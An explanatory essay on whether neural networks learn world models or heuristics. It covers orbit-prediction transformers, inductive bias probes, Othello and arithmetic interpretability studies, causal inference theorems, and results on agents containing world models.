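Here r₁ and r₂ are the bodies' distances from the centre of mass, a is half the long axis of their relative orbit, and T is the period. The ratio and the sum determine both masses and therefore the force. Vafa and colleagues again supplied two labels per trajectory, but this time tested the network on the rest of the same trajectories. The network still extrapolated poorly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

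So the missing mass can't be the whole explanation. But data can contain information that is still hard to extract. Two bodies of 0.005 solar masses each, 20 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, take almost 900 years to complete an orbit, so even 500 half-year steps cover little more than a quarter of it. Rounding positions to a grid also hides much of the pull. The Sun's gravity changes the Earth's step from one week to the next by about the width of one grid cell. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to this grid and to the long stretch of past positions that the network can use, which suggests changing how such models are built.

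### Three language models in 2025

*AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, raised a different objection, that the orbit network was too small. The article puts the network's 109 million parameters at about four orders of magnitude below the largest language models. Vafa and colleagues had run a small test relevant to this objection. They gave five simulated solar systems to each of three of the leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each system, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. It said that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin but didn't identify the numbers as forces. The models had to fill in the other 440 values.

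The task doesn't require knowing the planet's mass, because the ten known values come from the same system and a single constant accounts for the mass. In the example prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, multiplying each of the first two known values by the square of the planet's distance gives 0.0212. Anyone who tried an inverse-square law could have completed the list. Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression found formulas that were simpler than the small network's but also wrong.

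Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text, so the test was whether they would apply it without a hint. The result rests on five systems and one form of prompt. Because the models are proprietary, Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune them, and so couldn't run the inductive bias probe itself. Much more capable models have since replaced all three, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on the models of 2026, so the result is best read as describing those of mid-2025. Vafa summarized the work on orbits in an interview with MIT, saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

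### Lines and boards

The probe's results are clearer when the number of states is finite and the next move reveals most of what a model needs. Vafa and colleagues used Othello and the walker on a line, with a third move that leaves the walker where it is. They compared transformers with the older RNN and LSTM designs and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2, all of which carry a running summary from token to token. After next-token training, the top-ranked move was legal every time on a line of five positions and more than 99 percent of the time in Othello.

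The table gives the scores before and after next-token training. "Before" means that the fine-tuning started from random parameters.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.56 | 0.99 → 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.59 |
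| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.34 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.94 → 0.73 |

On the line, training clearly moved every network towards respecting the state. Scores were high when the line had only two positions and fell as it got longer. The transformer consistently did worst, which fits Teoh and colleagues' argument that transformers don't need to keep a compact summary of the present state, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

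Othello needed an extra precaution because two games that reach the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order. A model that only noted which squares players had used would therefore seem to rely on the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose one common position reached after ten moves and used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves. Every opening uses the same squares by the end, so noting them no longer helps. However, this means the scores come from a very small part of the game.

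These networks may group boards that allow the same next moves rather than extrapolate from the board itself, since they only need to know which moves are legal to predict the next token. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, many of the boards they got wrong still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues checked this by splitting D-IB in two. The transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of different boards with different legal moves and 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, so it was more likely to treat boards alike when their legal moves matched. On the line, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves, the scores were 0.71 and 0.63. The difference went the same way for all five kinds of network in both settings. It is only a tendency, since a network that always treated states with the same legal moves as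 identical would have scored 0 on those pairs.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, in which a linear probe read almost every square of an Othello board correctly from a network's activations. That network had trained on 20 million random games, whereas the networks here trained on 7.7 million moves, or about 130,000 full games. A network can also contain information without relying on it first when it learns a new task from a hundred examples.

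### Worse scores, better results

The Othello transformer's scores also seem to conflict with its accuracy on two tasks about the board. Next-token training lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.59 and hardly changed its R-IB (the drop from 0.71 to 0.67 is within the margin of error), which would suggest that the training made it worse at using the board. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer with and without this training to judge whether black or white had more discs, the training raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 percent. It also raised accuracy from 85.5 to 96.5 percent at judging whether black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half.

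This may be because the test gives each board a random yes or no, so two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated outputs. A network that represented the board square by square would tend to give such boards the same answer, which would worsen its D-IB. Counting discs, by contrast, rewards that tendency. The 210 openings probably add to the problem, because boards that come from the same ten moves are often very alike. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but a version of the test that gave similar boards similar outputs could test it.

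Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that networks with better scores do better on the new tasks. They combine the two scores into one ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which rises when either score improves. They give its correlations with accuracy on three board tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without a plus or minus sign, but the published scores give negative correlations of roughly −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9. In all five kinds of network, next-token training lowered the ratio and raised accuracy on every task. For the transformer, the ratio fell from 4.5 to 1.6. An appendix instead gives the ratio as R-IB/D-IB, which rises with accuracy but also rises when a network gets worse at telling states apart.

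The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the transformer's R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36; with 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85. At least on Othello, these scores are a poor guide to whether a network can use the board. The orbit test is less affected by this problem because its outputs are weighted sums of the state, so similar states get similar outputs.

### When fine-tuning changes what it measures

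Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the physics the researcher is looking for, because it alters the network's parameters. They repeated the experiment with force vectors on a transformer of the same size, and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. They tested both on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

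| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions themselves | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning changed the network's deeper layers the most. Activations there no longer resembled the original ones, and the individual units that had tracked the planet's speed and distance from the star tracked them less closely. Units that tracked mass were unaffected. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, so it was in effect predicting that the Sun pushes the planet away. The probe on the unchanged network did much better on most planets, but not on Venus, where its correlation was about 0.4.

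Fine-tuning can also make it look as if a model had already learned something when it hadn't. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of an exploding star, but none learned to predict it well, and a linear probe for the star's internal energy had an average error of 140 percent. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18 percent and raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the quantity during the test. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with flexible probes.

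The exploding-star result is a convincing warning, but the orbit result is weaker because the fine-tuning was unusually harsh. Internò and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 0.001, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.0005 and settled on 0.0002 for this task. The replication's fine-tuning data also contained only one star mass, the Sun's, so a network could lose information about other stars without increasing its fine-tuning error. The original test on our solar system had the same limitation, but the 9,000 systems behind the five formulas did not. Fine-tuning also doesn't always cause damage. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the fine-tuned network did about as well as the linear probe (correlations of 0.81 and 0.83). In the Othello experiments, going from 50 fine-tuning steps to 500 left the transformer's scores almost unchanged.

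Internò and colleagues also claim too much when they write that their probe recovers Newton's law. Their best formula is 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines, and neither mass appears in it as it does in the law. The simplest formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. They didn't compare against an untrained network either, although earlier work had shown how much probes can read from random parameters. For the turbulent gas, they recovered E ≈ 1.48·P, which is close to the true E = 1.5·P, but the pressure P was one of the network's inputs, so the probe only had to find a multiple of it.

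The larger difficulty is that a good predictor of orbits should pass the linear test however it makes its predictions. Successive positions give a planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it, so the force must be easy to recover from a network that is about to output the right next position. Internò and colleagues themselves derive a bound on the probe's error that depends on how well the network predicts and how nonlinear the target quantity is, but not on how the network makes its predictions. A network that fitted ellipses and continued them would therefore do just as well on the test as one that computed forces.

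The linear probe shows that the network has information about the force, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the state when it learns a new task. Someone who plans to fine-tune a foundation model for a new scientific task needs the second test, even if the fine-tuning caused the poor result. Neither test checks whether the network's predictions adjust correctly when something in the solar system, such as the star's mass, is changed.

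## What has to be built in or observed before a model can find a law

The orbit transformer did not learn a one-line law despite training on ten million solar systems. Liu and colleagues studied what it lacked. Several earlier programs had recovered physical laws from data, but their designers had built in strong assumptions, such as symmetries or a preference for short formulas. An ordinary transformer has very few of these. Liu and colleagues added three fairly weak assumptions, about space, error and time, and examined what a transformer then learned about orbits.

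### Tokens, noise and memory

In the original network, each coordinate of a planet's position was one of 7,000 tokens. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which here had 768 numbers. These start out random, so the embeddings of two neighbouring coordinates are no more alike than those of two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn the order of all 7,000 during training. Liu and colleagues took the trained network, released by Vafa and colleagues, and looked for a weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding that would recover the coordinate. The best one had an R² of only 0.86. When a circular orbit is plotted from the recovered coordinates, it breaks up into four clouds of points, one for each quarter of the circle, and much of the order within each quarter is lost.

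Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker, because computing a force requires a distance, which has to be computed from coordinates. That seems too strong, since the same network predicted next positions almost perfectly. It must have had finer information about position in a form that a weighted sum of embeddings doesn't capture.

Still, fewer tokens would have made the job easier. In small experiments on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits, the map's shortfall followed the formula

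1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of tokens and D the amount of training data. The formula doesn't hold for large networks. For the original 7,000 tokens and 20 billion training tokens, it would put the shortfall below 0.001, but the real one was 0.14. In larger experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of more data tailed off, while cutting the number of tokens to 128 improved the map a great deal. But a grid that coarse also limits how accurate a prediction can be.

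The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. They simulated planets on ellipses, gave a network 50 positions and had it generate the next 50, feeding each prediction back in as input. Small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew off to infinity. Tokens limit this growth because every prediction has to land on the grid.

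To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so that the network learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than tokens at every training set size they tried. Without the noise, tokens could still work better on large training sets, which probably explains the earlier result.

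The last assumption was that the future depends only on the recent past. For short time steps, a planet's next and previous positions are approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ r(t) + v·Δt + ½a·Δt²

r(t − Δt) ≈ r(t) − v·Δt + ½a·Δt²

where v is the velocity and a the acceleration at time t. Adding the two lines cancels the velocity. With Newton's law for the acceleration, this gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

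The formula's right-hand side contains only the last two positions and the star's GM. With the values Liu and colleagues used, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the formula misses the next position on a circular orbit of radius 1 by about one part in 10,000. It fails when a planet passes very close to the star, but even then two positions contain as many numbers as the planet's position and velocity together.

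A transformer normally has access to a much longer history. Liu and colleagues varied the number of past positions it could use and probed its activations for two sets of quantities. The first set was the force's size and two components. The second was the ellipse's length and width, and an arrow that points towards the closest approach and is longer for more stretched orbits. The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probes.

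| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Lengths in between gave intermediate results. As the history grew, the force became harder to read and the ellipse easier. (One caption in the paper's appendix reverses this.) The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would pick the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues attribute its greater accuracy to its resistance to noise, which makes sense. If each coordinate is off by 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, then continuing a straight line from two positions is off by about 0.22, while gravity moves a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 per step. A longer history lets the errors average out.

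### What the fixed star hides

Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the force on a planet, per unit of its own mass, was r/|r|³ towards the star. This depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks received as input. The ellipse is also available to both, because with GM = 1 the last two positions largely determine the orbit. So the probes show which quantities are easy to read from each network, but they don't show that either network lacks the information for the other description.

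As with Internò and colleagues' probe, any network that predicts positions well is likely to pass a linear test for the components of the force. This may be why the long-history network still scored about 0.9. Recovering the size of the force is better evidence, because 1/r² is not a weighted sum of coordinates. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so we don't know whether the short-history network uses the force to make its predictions.

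Two positions are also enough only because GM never changes. If stars differ in mass, the last two positions no longer determine the next one, and a network needs at least a third to work out how strongly the star pulls:

GM ≈ |r|² · |r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)| / Δt²

The stars in the original orbit experiment differed in mass, and every prediction depended on the star's mass, which two past positions would not have revealed. Three might not have been enough either, because the grid obscured so much of the star's pull. A long history helps a model estimate an unknown star's mass, though it also makes curve-fitting easier.

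The short-history network would fail the earlier test of doubling the star's mass, because it trained only on GM = 1 and would go on predicting the old pull. A sudden push on the planet would be a fairer way to compare the two networks. Two positions recorded after the push contain the new velocity, so the short-history network should follow the new orbit at once. A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

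In a plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues write that the key was a few simple assumptions rather than more data or larger models. Their experiments support the narrower claim that limiting the history changed which description a network learned, with no law of motion built in. They also say that the law is impossible to learn without such assumptions, but a few failures at particular sizes can't establish that.

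### Gravity from a network that already has F = ma

A network with much more built in has recovered the law of gravity as a formula. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, training the network on the first 30 years and keeping the rest for checking. The positions came from a NASA service that calculates them from a physical model fitted to observations, so they were much cleaner than a telescope's record.

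Their model is a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network f takes in the displacement between two bodies and one adjustable number for each, and outputs an arrow. The program then computes each body's acceleration as

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) · Σⱼ f(mᵢ, mⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

Dividing by mᵢ imposes Newton's second law, F = ma, and makes the adjustable number act as a mass. The program computes one arrow for each pair of bodies, then applies it to one body and its exact opposite to the other, which imposes Newton's third law. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole solar system at random during training so that the model would not favor any direction in space. They did not supply the masses or how force depends on mass and distance.

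After training, the predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2 percent. The researchers then isolated the part that computes the arrows and ran symbolic regression on 500 of its inputs and outputs. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than a hundred million candidate formulas. It also predicted the planets' paths better than the network, whose predictions drifted from the true orbits after several months.

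The masses were less accurate, with an average error of 9.1 percent. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 percent. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect anything else, such as Saturn's small moon Phoebe. As with the light planets in the orbit experiment, the masses of such bodies can't be determined from their motions, so a better network wouldn't help.

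Newton also had the laws of motion before he had the law of gravity, so this is a fair model of one step in his work. But Lemos and colleagues didn't test whether a network could find the framework of forces and masses on its own, and they say that nobody can discover a theory without some constraints on the search. Their task was also easier than the orbit transformer's in one respect. They had a single solar system and could adjust one number per body, while the transformer had to work out a new star's mass from each sequence of positions.

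### Two genes and an arrow

The transformer's failure and the graph network's success show that assumptions matter in practice. In some cases, theory can also establish that no learner could succeed without them, however much data it had.

Suppose that biologists measure the activity of two genes, X and Y, in a great many cells. They rescale the measurements so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they find a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps X drives Y:

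X = N₁

Y = 0.8·X + 0.6·N₂

N₁ and N₂ are independent random influences, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Or perhaps Y drives X:

Y = N₁

X = 0.8·Y + 0.6·N₂

In both cases the variances are 1 (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1) and the correlation is 0.8. When two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, their averages, variances and correlation determine everything about how they occur together. The two accounts therefore predict the same observations, so measuring more cells would not help to choose between them.

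An experiment with one kind of intervention would distinguish the two accounts, given enough cells to average out the noise. If the biologists force X to 2 in every cell, Y rises to an average of 1.6 under the first account but stays at 0 under the second.

It doesn't rule out every other possibility. A hidden factor H could drive both genes:

X = √0.8·H + √0.2·N₁

Y = √0.8·H + √0.2·N₂

This account also gives the same observations. Forcing X leaves Y unchanged, just as it does when Y drives X, so to tell the two accounts apart the biologists must run a second experiment in which they force Y and measure X.

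Assumptions can sometimes replace an experiment. If the random influences did not follow a bell curve, and the biologists were willing to assume a linear relation and no hidden factor, they could work out the direction of causation from the observations alone. Variation already in the data can also replace an experiment. If a simulation draws each star's mass at random, independently of its planets' orbits, the data amount to a randomised experiment on mass, even though the network trained on them never sets the mass itself.

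### Seeing, doing and imagining

The two-gene case is an instance of a general result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a system with a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it sorts questions about such a system into three layers. Seeing covers what tends to occur together, doing covers what would happen after an intervention, and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

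Even experiments can leave questions of this last kind open. Suppose half of all patients survive an illness, with or without a certain drug. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. A randomised trial would give the same result in both cases, but a patient who died untreated would have survived with the drug only in the second.

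By the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered for almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for any model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Where the variables depend on one another, the proof builds this second model by letting a single background factor drive all of them, much like H in the gene example. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a topological notion of size. It proves that substantive causal conclusions can be drawn without assumptions only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly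 small in that sense.

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes almost nothing about the system, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against concluding from it that causal inference from observations is hopeless. Researchers who know part of the causal structure, such as which variables can't affect which others, can often calculate the effect of an intervention nobody has made. Lemos and colleagues relied on knowledge of this kind when they built in the laws of motion.

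### Which variables?

The biologists studying genes knew which two quantities to measure, but a network that learns from images has to work out which quantities determine the pixels. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each independent factor, such as an object's size or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that a network cannot, in general, find such a representation from unlabelled data alone, though researchers had hoped for some years that it could.

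Take a program that draws a square. It picks the square's position z₁ and its size z₂ independently, each from the same bell curve, but a learner sees only the finished pictures. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Another program could pick u₁ and u₂ first, convert them to a position and a size, and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. So a learner can't determine from the pictures whether position and size are the basic quantities or only mixtures of u₁ and u₂. Locatello and colleagues show that for any two or more independent, continuously varying factors, there are infinitely many such mixtures in which every new quantity depends on all the old ones.

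They also tested six methods designed to avoid this. They trained 12,600 networks, using six settings, 50 random starting points and seven sets of images for each method. The starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method. The researchers also couldn't pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors. The images were simple and the methods are now old, so the experiment gives little evidence about what current networks do in practice, but the proof doesn't depend on the method.

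A physical model could likewise store two mixtures of a star's mass and a planet's distance, and predict just as well as if it stored the mass and distance themselves. Information about an intervention can help rule out such mixtures. If only the square's size changes between two pictures, and the learner is told that only one basic quantity changed, then u₁ and u₂ can't be the basic quantities, because both changed.

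Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that even partial data from an intervention can settle the direction of causation. In the gene example, suppose a second batch of cells comes from a laboratory where a drug acts directly on Y alone, and the biologists measure only X in this batch. If the distribution of X has shifted, Y affects X. The biologists can infer this without measuring X and Y together after the change, but they must know which gene the drug acts on.

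### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt also reversed the question of what data a learner needs to find causes. They asked what a system must have learned if it copes well with interventions.

To see how the argument works, let each gene be simply on or off, and let an agent bet on whether Y is on. The agent can't see either gene. It knows only that with probability q the experimenters will force X on, and that otherwise they will force Y off. Write p for the probability that Y is on when X has been forced on. A bet on "on" then wins with probability qp, and a bet on "off" with probability 1 − qp. The best bet changes when qp = ½, so

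p = 1/(2q)

If an optimal agent switches its bet at q = 5/8, then p must be 0.8. Anyone who knows the rules of the bet can use the agent's choices alone to work out how X affects Y. If Y were on in half of all cells and X had no effect on it, the agent would have no reason to switch below q = 1.

Richens and Everitt apply this reasoning to whole networks of variables. For almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, an agent's optimal choices under every mixture of such interventions determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its success. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model has small errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

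The conditions are demanding. The agent has to do well, without further training, after interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, though it knows which change has occurred. Its decisions must not affect the variables that determine its success, so the result covers predictions and diagnoses but not a robot moving through a room. The best decision also has to depend on the state of the environment. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where X changes how widely Y varies but never its average, and the agent's success depends only on the average.

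*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do affect their surroundings. Suppose an agent walks along a line, and each attempt to step right from position 2 succeeds with some unknown probability p. The agent can choose between two goals. It can start by moving left, and then at most k of its next n attempts at that step must succeed, or it can start by moving right, and then more than k must succeed. A capable agent will start in the direction that goes with the likelier outcome. If n is 100 and the agent switches its first move from right to left when k reaches about 70, then p must be about 0.7.

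The general result covers agents that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and that reach every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Someone who can observe only their choices can estimate the probability p of any change of state with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Goals of 101 steps reduce the error to 0.1 when p = 0.5 and the agent is half as successful as the best one (δ = 0.5). Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. This version recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

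How far ahead an agent plans matters a great deal here. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent's goals all concern the next state, perfect performance puts no limits on what the transition probabilities might be, so the agent needs no world model in their sense.

The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two conditions and reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. Agents that act at random still can't avoid learning about their environment, though their choices give a less accurate estimate of it. Cifuentes also notes that when observations hide part of the state, even an optimal agent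 may not need to know the true probabilities.

Neither theorem gives much reason to expect a law inside a passive predictor such as the orbit transformer. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of probabilities for the next state, given the present state and an action. A next-token predictor is already trained to output something similar, without the actions, whether or not it has found a law. Richens and colleagues add that the probabilities in a world model generally don't reveal which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so an agent can master every goal in one environment without knowing enough to cope with a changed one.

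The 2024 theorem requires more. It applies to prediction tasks, but only if the predictor stays accurate after every intervention the theorem covers. The orbit transformer was not given changes in a star's mass as input or trained to predict their effects. Even a predictor that met the condition would only have to contain the information in a causal model. Both theorems work from an agent's choices, so a huge table of the right responses would satisfy them as well as Newton's formula would.

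Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn the causal model if the training data don't determine it, and so can't learn to cope with the full range of interventions either. More measurements of undisturbed cells would not help a network predict what happens when someone forces gene X on, unless its designers had built in an assumption that settles which way the causation runs.

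## Telling a world model from a collection of heuristics

A formula and a huge table of correct responses would both satisfy the theorems about capable agents, but most people would say that only the formula is a model. A trained network may lie somewhere between the two. It is usually too small to store every case, but it may rely on many narrow rules that together give the right answer nearly every time. Researchers have examined the inner workings of several networks to find out how they get their answers.

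### A thousand patterns on an Othello board

To find the legal moves in Othello, a player has to check each empty square for lines of opposing discs to trap, in up to eight directions. A trapped line can be any length from one disc up to as many as the board has room for. Each combination of square, direction and length is a separate pattern, and an eight-by-eight board has 1,036 of them. A program could store all of these patterns or the one rule that generates them.

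In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a group of student researchers examined individual neurons in the Othello network whose internal board others had already read and edited. They report that 610 neurons worked much like entries on the list. Each switched on almost exactly when the board contained one of a few patterns that make one particular move legal. In three of the network's eight layers, such neurons covered 75 percent of the patterns. Switching off a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average, so several neurons probably contribute to predicting each move.

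The network also seems to fill in its internal board using narrow rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to those squares. It sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and the network then needs more layers to arrive at the right board. The students could not rule out that the network also has a compact procedure, but their best guess was that it has only the rules.

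A person would keep track of an Othello game by taking the board after the last move and turning over the right discs. A transformer can't easily do this, because it processes each move in a fixed number of layers, and an early layer can't use what a later layer has worked out about previous moves. The previous board is therefore complete too late to help in working out the current one. For this reason, a commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thought it plausible that the network's rules are close to the best method available to it.

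### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in four language models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The models score each possible answer and output the highest-scoring one. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds strongly because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range.

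Together, such neurons can produce an exact answer that none of them singles out alone. Suppose a second one raises the scores of numbers from 130 to 165, a third raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and each of the three adds one point. Then 138, 148, 168 and 178 get two points each, and only the answer, 158, gets three.

In the real models, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in a certain range". Their standard for a match was fairly loose, since they accepted an overlap of just over 60 percent between the cases that activated a neuron and the cases that fitted the rule.

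They then switched off every neuron that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, but many answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they switched off only the neurons whose rules fitted a particular problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In one model, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

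In a sample of 100 problems, Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. However, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the problems the model got wrong.

### Addition on a circle

A much smaller network learned a method that can be written in a few lines. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

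The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a becomes the angle wa. The network stores the cosine and sine of wa and wb, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. In effect, the network turns a dial by the first angle and then by the second, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn changes nothing. It then gives each possible answer c the score

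cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One value of k isn't enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any of the five waves and improved when they kept only those waves, so hardly anything else in the output was helping.

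The network first memorised the training pairs, while its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. The circular method then developed gradually over about 8,000 passes through the data, so for much of its training the network contained both a table of memorised answers and an algorithm. It then lost what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. This change depended on a training penalty for large parameters. Nanda and colleagues found that without that penalty or something like it, the networks did not get past memorising. The circular method isn't the only compact one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", or several algorithms in parallel.

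Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models also add this way. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had already studied. They describe a model's activations for a number from 0 to 99 by the number's position on a straight line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and circles form a kind of spiral, or helix.

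To test whether a model represents numbers as a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number and swapped in activations for the right one. Activations computed from the helix restored 86 percent as much support for the right answer as the real activations did, but only 66 percent as much when the problem was multiplying by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, and they say the method may be one of several that the models use.

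The two accounts of language models are more alike than they seem. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to results ending in 8 could follow a wave with a period of 10. Even in the network that adds on a circle, 433 of the 512 neurons each mostly follow one of the five waves. Someone who classified them one at a time might report a collection of neurons that each respond to a striped pattern of inputs and raise the scores of certain answers. But one formula describes what all of them contribute. In the language models, replacing the most important neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75 percent of the performance, so the models may also use rules that don't belong to any such formula.

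### Counting instead of keeping track

A compact method can also be correct without following the system from state to state. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that have to report the state of a finite automaton after every item in a sequence. The obvious method applies the transition rule once per item, but a transformer has far fewer layers than the sequence has items. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can still get every state right with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and for many automata doesn't grow at all.

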